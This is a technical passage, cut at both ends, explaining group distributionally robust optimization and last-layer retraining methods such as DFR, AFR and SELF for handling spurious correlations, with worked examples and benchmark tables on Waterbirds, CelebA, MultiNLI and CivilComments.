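$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x),y\right)\right].$$

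If 𝒬 contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may be implausible, and training against it then lowers accuracy on realistic data for no benefit. Group DRO restricts 𝒬 to mixtures of the known groups. If *P<sub>g</sub>* is the distribution of examples within group *g*, each member of 𝒬 has the form Σ *q<sub>g</sub>P<sub>g</sub>*, where the shares *q<sub>g</sub>* are non-negative and sum to 1. This allows waterbirds on land to be more common at test time than in training, but assumes that the photographs of them come from the same distribution.

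Each group's share of the training set often reflects accidents of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which each group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. The groups' shares depend on how often doctors happened to order each combination, and clinical practice may change.

Under a mixture, the expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses *L<sub>g</sub>*. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the group with the highest loss has all the weight. Hence

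$$\sup_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)=\max_g L_g(\theta),\qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose a Waterbirds model has a loss of 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.8 on landbirds on water, 1.6 on waterbirds on land and 0.3 on waterbirds on water. The ERM objective is 0.15, the group-balanced objective is 0.69 and the group DRO objective is 1.6. If a change to the parameters lowers the loss on waterbirds on land to 1.5 but raises the loss on landbirds on land to 0.25, the ERM objective nearly doubles and the group-balanced objective rises slightly, but the group DRO objective falls to 1.5. The losses on the other groups don't affect the group DRO objective until one of them becomes the highest.

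### The training algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on the whole training set after every change to the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a running weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group. The weights start out equal, and each training step does four things:

1. Pick a group *g* at random, with equal probability for every group, and then pick an example (*x*, *y*) from it.
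2. Raise that group's weight exponentially with the loss on the example: *q<sub>g</sub>* ← *q<sub>g</sub>* exp(η<sub>q</sub> ℓ).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η<sub>θ</sub> *q<sub>g</sub>* ∇ℓ.

The step size η<sub>q</sub> controls how quickly the weights change. If it were zero, the weights would stay equal and the procedure would amount to group upsampling. In practice, networks train on small batches, so one step can update several groups. The table shows an update of all four groups with η<sub>q</sub> = 1 and the losses from the example above.

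| Group | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × e<sup>loss</sup> | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.11 |
| Landbird on water | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.23 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.238 | 0.52 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.337 | 0.14 |

If the losses stayed the same, the weight on waterbirds on land would reach 0.76 after a second update and 0.98 after five, close to the single-group solution. The exponents add up across updates, so 100 updates with a step size of 0.01 would then have the same effect as one update with a step size of 1. In real training, the extra weight lowers the loss on that group, bringing it closer to the losses on the other groups.

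An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual updates add less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

They also proved that the algorithm converges if the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that its graph never curves downwards and every local minimum is a global one. Let ε<sub>T</sub> be the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over *T* steps and the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters achieve. With *K* groups,

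$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2K\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\ln K\right)}{T}},$$

where the constants *B* bound the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly like *K*² ln *K*, so going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies it by up to 768. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduced the growth in the number of examples needed to *K* ln *K*, a factor of 48 in the same comparison. That is within a logarithmic factor of the best any algorithm can do.

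The convexity condition holds for logistic regression on fixed features but fails for neural networks. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees for DRO still cover only convex problems. They prove a guarantee for a single artificial neuron with arbitrary errors in its labels, but the result is optimal only up to a constant factor. For deep networks, the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

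Several recent papers report problems with the group weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which studies CT scans with only five training examples in one group, describes how the weights collapse onto a single hard group when the step size is large and the dataset is small. To prevent this, it penalises departures from equal weights. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the weights equal for the first few epochs because group DRO is very sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples early in training.

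In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models to find and categorise passages in messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.9 F1 points on main categories and 1.6 on subcategories (F1 combines precision and recall). A version that smoothed each group's loss over many batches and gave extra weight only to groups that remained hard improved all four models. The groups were categories of message, with no spurious attribute, so the result is better evidence about the algorithm's stability than about shortcuts.

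### When the network fits all its training data

Sagawa and colleagues' central finding is that group DRO often achieves little with the usual training settings. A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. Every group's average loss is then close to zero too, including the highest. A network trained by ERM to that point has already minimised the group DRO objective, even if it classifies the minority groups badly on new data.

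They trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, first with standard settings and then with two kinds of stronger regularization. One was an L2 penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. The other was stopping training early, after one epoch on Waterbirds (instead of 300), one on CelebA (instead of 50) and three on MultiNLI (instead of 20). Each cell gives the accuracy of ERM, then that of group DRO.

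| Setting | Dataset | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% / 100.0% | 60.0% / 76.9% | 97.3% / 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% / 100.0% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 94.8% / 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% / 99.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% | 82.5% / 82.0% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 95.7% / 96.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% / 93.4% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 95.8% / 93.5% |
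| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% / 74.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% | 93.8% / 93.2% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% / 85.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 94.6% / 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% / 83.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.4% |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although the paper's discussion treats all three results as showing no improvement. Many different networks fit the Waterbirds training set perfectly, and changing the group weights during training may have led to a better one.

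Regularization restores the trade-off between groups, because a network that can't fit every training example must make some errors, and ERM concentrates them in the smallest groups. With the L2 penalty, worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% under ERM but stayed at 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Without group DRO, regularization lowered worst-group test accuracy on the image datasets. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping.

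With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's. The type of regularization that works depends on the model. On MultiNLI, L2 penalties either did not change BERT's worst-group accuracy or lowered it, and only early stopping helped.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this finding in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They extended the previous section's argument, that fixed weights lose their effect on separable data, to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO.

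The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to θ. The weights change only those multiples, so the total change in θ is always a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore gives the same θ as ERM from the same starting point. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, so the result holds approximately for them, with an error that shrinks as the width grows.

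A weak penalty doesn't change this. If a regularized model's training loss still falls below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. The penalty has to be strong enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters under a penalty of 0.1 and to different parameters under a penalty of 10. The theory assumes very long training, so it does not rule out gains from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that very wide networks may not reflect how ordinary ones behave.

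### Adjusting for group size

Even a strongly regularised network generalises less well from small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong L2 penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Group DRO minimises the training loss, which underestimates the smallest group's loss on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that stands in for this gap:

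$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{adj}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

The constant *C* is a hyperparameter. With *C* = 2, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as worse than the larger one until its training loss is 0.23 lower. Adding the same terms to the ERM objective would not change the best θ, because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

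On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, which removed more than a third of the errors in that group, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting *C* too high overcorrects, and at *C* = 4 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose in the smaller groups but fell in the larger ones.

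Choosing *C* and the penalty strength requires validation data with enough minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would probably be harder and noisier on a validation set more skewed than theirs. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept the strong correlation in their small validation sets and found that having too few minority examples made the choice of hyperparameters unreliable.

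A group can also have a high loss because its examples are inherently difficult, for instance because they come from a bad camera. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, point out that group DRO then optimises for that group alone, improving it slightly while making performance on the other groups much worse. One of their illustrations shows how strongly group DRO evens out performance. With a linear classifier on two subpopulations, ERM was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while DRO was right on 83% and 82%.

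Słowik and Bottou propose subtracting a calibration constant *r<sub>g</sub>* from each group's loss before taking the maximum. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment is the special case *r<sub>g</sub>* = −*C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>*. For difficult groups, Słowik and Bottou suggest setting *r<sub>g</sub>* to the lowest loss that the same type of model reaches when trained on that group alone, so that each group is compared with its own best result. This works for subpopulations that contain several labels, but it does not help with the groups used on Waterbirds or CelebA. Every example in one of those groups has the same label, so a model trained on that group alone could always predict that label, which makes every constant zero.

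Zhang and colleagues limit the influence of outlying groups differently, by minimising the average of the *k* highest group losses. With *k* = 2, the objective in the Waterbirds example would be 1.2, the average of 1.6 and 0.8, and landbirds on water would count as much as waterbirds on land.

### Comparison with fixed weights

Upweighting by inverse group size uses the same labels as group DRO and is simpler, so group DRO needs to perform better to justify its added complexity. Sagawa and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of the two methods, tuning the L2 penalty and the stopping point for both. The sampling errors, in brackets, reflect only the limited number of test examples.

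| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

Group DRO's leads of 3.4 and 5.6 points on the image datasets are at most about twice their combined sampling error, and it had one more hyperparameter to tune there, the constant *C*. The result is much clearer on MultiNLI, where upweighting did worse than ERM both on the worst group and on average, while group DRO gained 11 points. Idrissi and colleagues later saw the same pattern, with group balancing furthest behind group DRO on MultiNLI.

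Weighting groups by inverse size is based on the assumption that small groups are the hard ones. In MultiNLI, it gives each entailment example with a negation word 44 times the weight of one without, although ERM already does fairly well on the smaller group. Sagawa and colleagues believe that upweighting overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO can lower a small group's weight once its loss is low.

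Sagawa and colleagues show that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, some set of fixed group weights does as well as group DRO, because the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under those weights. This is not guaranteed for other losses. As a convex example, take a model with a single parameter θ and two groups, with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The higher of the two losses is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both are about 0.44. Minimising a weighted average with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives the same θ. Equal weights give θ = 0.8, where the worse group has a loss of 0.64.

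For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a parameter between 0 and 1. At one setting, θ\*, the higher of the two losses is 0.6, the lowest achievable value. At two other settings, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, one point has a very low loss and the other a loss of 1.0. If the low loss were 0, equal weights would give an average of 0.5 at either setting, below 0.6, and unequal weights would give an even lower average at one of them. Every choice of weights therefore leads to θ<sub>1</sub> or θ<sub>2</sub>, where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

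Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much in practice. They prove that any local minimum of the DRO problem where the group losses are differentiable is also a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of some weighted average of those losses. In a case like the counterexample, that point can be a maximum of the weighted average, but algorithms that alternate between updating weights and parameters don't find such solutions either. Large networks also seem unlikely to end up there, because their losses are almost flat in most directions and curve upwards in a few. Słowik and Bottou conclude that an efficient DRO algorithm differs little from ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

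However, the weights of that mixture are unknown in advance because, as Sagawa and colleagues note, they depend on the DRO solution. Computing them is therefore no easier than running group DRO. On this reading, the algorithm's main practical benefit is that it finds suitable weights during training.

### Uncertain group membership

Group DRO assigns every example to exactly one group, but some Waterbirds backgrounds contain both land and water. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, allow partial membership. They train a separate classifier to predict the spurious attribute, using the group-labelled validation set, and apply it to the training set. Its output gives the share *s<sub>ig</sub>* with which example *i* belongs to group *g*. If it rates a landbird's background as 70% land and 30% water, the loss on that image counts 0.7 towards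 landbirds on land and 0.3 towards landbirds on water. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i s_{ig}\,\ell\left(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\right)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i s_{ig},$$

which reduces to group DRO with size adjustments when every share is 0 or 1. The method, PG-DRO, needs no group labels on the training set. Its worst-group accuracies were still slightly higher than those of group DRO with full labels:

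| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 88.7% | 77.5% | 69.1% |
| PG-DRO | validation only | 91.0% | 90.0% | 78.9% | 73.6% |

The first three differences are within or close to the variation between runs. A controlled comparison by Ghosal and Li gives better evidence about partial membership. They took the predictions of the same attribute classifier and either rounded them to a single group or kept them as probabilities. Keeping the probabilities raised worst-group accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds and from 88.6% to 90.0% on CelebA. When the attribute classifier had only 5% of the validation labels, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 87.5% to 89.4% on CelebA. Partial membership thus appears to compensate for errors in predicted group labels. Keeping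 the probabilities made no difference on CelebA with a semi-supervised attribute classifier, which also learned from images without group labels.

The given groups may also mix examples where a shortcut works with examples where it fails. Group-conditional DRO (2021), described in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), addresses this by letting example weights vary within groups as well as between them.

### Shifts within a group

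Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but treats the training examples of each group as representative. With 56 waterbirds on land, that is a strong assumption. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, also allow the examples within each group to shift. Let *z*(*x*) be the features that the network computes just before its final layer *h*. The training objective is

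$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\ \max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le \epsilon_g}\ \ell\left(h(z'),y\right)\right],\qquad \epsilon_g=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Before each weight update, the algorithm moves the example's features a small step, of at most ε<sub>g</sub>, in the direction that increases the loss. It then uses the altered features to update the group weights and the network as in group DRO. The limit ε<sub>g</sub> is larger for smaller groups, and for waterbirds on land it is 7.9 times the limit for landbirds on land.

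To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed one minority group in each of three benchmarks so that its training and test examples differed. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In CelebA, blond men had no glasses in the training set and wore glasses in the test set. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious attribute, they rotated the minority test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

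| Benchmark | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

A shift in glasses alone lowered group DRO's accuracy on CelebA by almost 30 points, and the hierarchical method recovered 12 of them. On the original benchmarks, its gains were about one point or less. The method's designers chose the shifts, which affect only one group at a time, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain. The more general concern is that group DRO's high worst-group score on the standard CelebA test set did not predict its drop in accuracy under the shift.

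Both methods unexpectedly did better on the shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original. Jo and colleagues attribute this to a known error in which three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". With the labels corrected, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original test set and the hierarchical method reached 95.1%.

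## Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining takes much less compute than group DRO, which trains the whole network. A developer trains the network by ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer on held-out labelled examples.

The earlier layers of the network turn an input *x* into a list of numbers *z*(*x*), the features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50). The final layer is a linear classifier that scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. On Waterbirds, some features may respond to the bird and others to the background. If the network fails on waterbirds in a forest because its final layer puts too much weight on the background features, new weights can correct that, but only if some features carry information about the bird.

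### What the features contain

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation, then evaluated them on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation with background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
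| 100% correlation (no minority images) | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any minority images mislabelled more than 60% of its worst group, but reached about 94% accuracy when the backgrounds were removed. It had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network that never saw a misleading background. The class score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and combines them at the end.

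Blanking out the background is an imperfect test, because a network can use an empty area as a cue too. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted new final layers on group-balanced data. In one experiment, they trained a small network to sort coloured digits into five classes, and every training digit had the colour of its class. Retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. When 5% of the original training digits had a different colour, the increase was from 40.8% to 91.6%.

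### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the network by ERM on the whole training set, without balancing classes or groups.
2. Run the group-labelled validation examples through the network, save their features, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
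4. Fit a logistic regression on this balanced subset, with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_1+C\sum_i\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right),$$

where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant *C* is the only hyperparameter, and smaller values mean a stronger penalty. To choose it, the developer fits on half of the validation set and compares worst-group accuracy on the other half. The final fit then uses the whole validation set.

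On Waterbirds, the two smallest validation groups have 133 images each, so each regression has 532 images for 2,048 features, and many different weightings fit the data perfectly. The L1 penalty drops irrelevant features by favouring solutions with many weights of exactly zero. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. Averaging the weights of linear models is the same as averaging their scores, and it uses more images from the larger groups than a single draw would. On CelebA, one regression reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

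The gains on the four benchmarks were large. CivilComments scores here use the 16 overlapping groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst group | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR, worst group | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| ERM, average | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
| DFR, average | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 87.2% |

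DFR roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and trailed it by three points on MultiNLI, although it used no group labels on the training set. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

Part of the Waterbirds gain comes from the validation set's better group balance. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of that set without any balancing and still reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy.

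The method works even when the starting network is poor. With a stronger L2 penalty in ERM training, the Waterbirds network scored 24.1% on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to 88.0%. Retraining more of the network didn't help. Retraining the last block of layers from scratch on the balanced data gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and retraining every layer gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear classifier but too few to learn features.

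### Why the held-out data should be new to the network

A developer with group labels on the training set could draw the balanced subsets from there and skip the held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, and worst-group accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks:

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
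| Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training set, minority groups left out of ERM | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Retraining on CelebA's validation set gave a result almost eight points better than retraining on its training set, even though the validation set has only 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to ERM having already fitted the minority training images, partly by memorising them. The features of these images therefore differ from those of new images in the same group, so a last layer fitted to them meets a different distribution at test time. Plots of the Waterbirds features showed this shift in the minority groups.

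In the third row of the table, which tests the explanation, ERM training left out the minority groups, and only the last layer was fitted to them. Leaving them out made the networks much worse before retraining, with worst-group accuracies of 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. But after retraining, they did better than networks whose ERM training had included those groups, except on Waterbirds, where the two were about equal.

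### How much of group DRO's gain is in the last layer

If ERM already learns good features, methods that train the whole network for robustness may also work mainly by improving the final layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After DFR retrained the final layers, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO.

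Izmailov and colleagues compared networks on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Some of the networks were trained with class or group weights. After retraining, none of the robust training methods they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

The benefit of early stopping had a similar explanation. Networks trained for too long often did badly on the worst group, but retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost performance. Long training had shifted weight towards the spurious features without erasing the core ones.

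Architecture and pretraining made a bigger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with average accuracy before it. ConvNeXt, a newer image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence about learning when a shortcut is present, though. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and a ConvNeXt reached 94%. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes.

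*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves several checkpoints during training, fits a group-balanced last layer to each, and keeps the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. A checkpoint that performs poorly with its original last layer may be the best one after retraining. The paper reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same group labels. ProME also changes how the features are trained, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the selection rule. Izmailov and colleagues had found that the length of training made relatively little difference once the last layer was retrained.

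### Class-balanced retraining

DFR still needs group labels to fit the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the held-out set by class rather than by group and tuned no hyperparameters, so they needed no group labels.

One experiment measured how much minority data last-layer retraining needs. For CelebA, the retraining set began with 92 held-out images from each group. Some of the blond men, the worst group, were then replaced with blond women, which kept the classes balanced and the total unchanged. The other benchmarks were handled the same way. On average, retraining with a quarter of the original worst-group data achieved 67% of the improvement over ERM that the full balanced set gave.

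The next table gives LaBonte and colleagues' worst-group accuracies, with CivilComments scored on four groups. Their version of DFR uses balanced sampling and an L2 penalty instead of subsampling and an L1 penalty. The three rows marked SELF show results for a second method, selective last-layer finetuning.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, all data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 61.4% |
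| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| Retraining, class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| SELF, misclassified examples | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

Class-balanced retraining averaged 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing. It nearly matched DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments but fell 13 points short on CelebA, where balancing the classes still leaves about 16 blond women for every blond man. Balancing had almost no effect on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal.

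The held-out set can come from the data already available. LaBonte and colleagues also split that data at random, ran class-balanced ERM on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points. They called it a "free lunch" because it needs no new data or labels, but couldn't explain why it worked even though both parts were equally skewed. Splitting the data lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, probably because ERM there still benefited from more training data.

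### Weighting and selecting held-out examples

Two other methods use a network's predictions to find held-out examples that are likely to come from minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and retrain its last layer on the remaining 20%. An ERM network can classify all its own training examples correctly, but on new data it still does worse on the minority groups, so its held-out mistakes point towards them. If *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of held-out example *i*, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) assigns the weight

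$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

where β<sub>y</sub> is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class *y*. It then minimises

$$\sum_i\mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi)+\lambda\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_2^2,$$

where φ contains the parameters of the last layer and φ̂ their values after ERM. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, which protects accuracy on the majority groups.

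If γ is zero, images are weighted only by class. At γ = 4.4, a waterbird image that the network gives a 5% chance of being a waterbird has about 63 times the weight of one it gives a 99% chance. At this setting, each Waterbirds group had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, compared with between 1.2% and 73% of the training images.

AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments (16 groups). On a pneumonia task that combines chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the spurious attribute, ERM scored 4.4%, AFR 56.0% and DFR 59.8%. AFR's extra step added an average of 6% to ERM's training time.

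AFR needs group labels only to choose γ, λ and the stopping point. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly all of its gain with just five labelled validation examples, while DFR overfitted them and did worse than ERM. With more labels, DFR overtook AFR on CelebA.

CelebA also shows the limit of weighting examples by the first model's mistakes. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so they get most of the extra weight. Weights based on the true groups would have given 86% worst-group accuracy. To test whether a better formula could help, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to balance the groups using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. The network couldn't balance them either, so the predictions and labels apparently don't contain enough information to separate blond men from blond women.

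LaBonte and colleagues' SELF fits the last layer to a small selection of held-out examples. Given two models *f* and *g*, it picks the *n* examples from the held-out set *X* with the highest total cost,

$$D=\arg\max_{S\subseteq X,\ |S|=n}\ \sum_{x\in S}c\left(f(x),g(x)\right),$$

and then fine-tunes the existing last layer on *D* with balanced classes. In the best version overall, *f* is the final network, *g* is a copy saved early in training, and *c* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their predicted probabilities differ. This needs no labels to make the selection, so someone has to label only the chosen examples. That took as few as 20 class labels, and always less than 3% of the held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues still used group labels to choose settings such as *n*.

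The alternative is to select the examples that the final network gets most wrong. On CivilComments, this scored 62.7%, compared with 79.1% for disagreement. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that misclassified examples include the hardest and noisiest ones, while disagreement finds the uncertain ones. Disagreement can also identify minority examples regardless of which of the two models relies more on the shortcut. This matters on CivilComments because worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early copy was less biased than the final network.

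The evidence that careful selection helps is mixed. Both criteria raised the share of worst-group examples, but on CivilComments, fine-tuning on random examples did about as well as fine-tuning on examples selected by disagreement. On CelebA, random examples came within four points, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Part of SELF's gain may come from starting with the existing weights and using few examples.

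### Why retraining helps

LaBonte and colleagues' "free lunch" result implied that retraining the last layer might correct a shortcut even with data as skewed as the original training set. Hill and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tried to explain this result.

Their first hypothesis combined two known effects. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average when a network trains for a long time. Majority groups dominate that average, so the last layer would become biased towards them. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, because the network never trained on those examples. Refitting the last layer on these features by gradient descent would then move it towards the maximum-margin classifier, which earlier theory had linked to good worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

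To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

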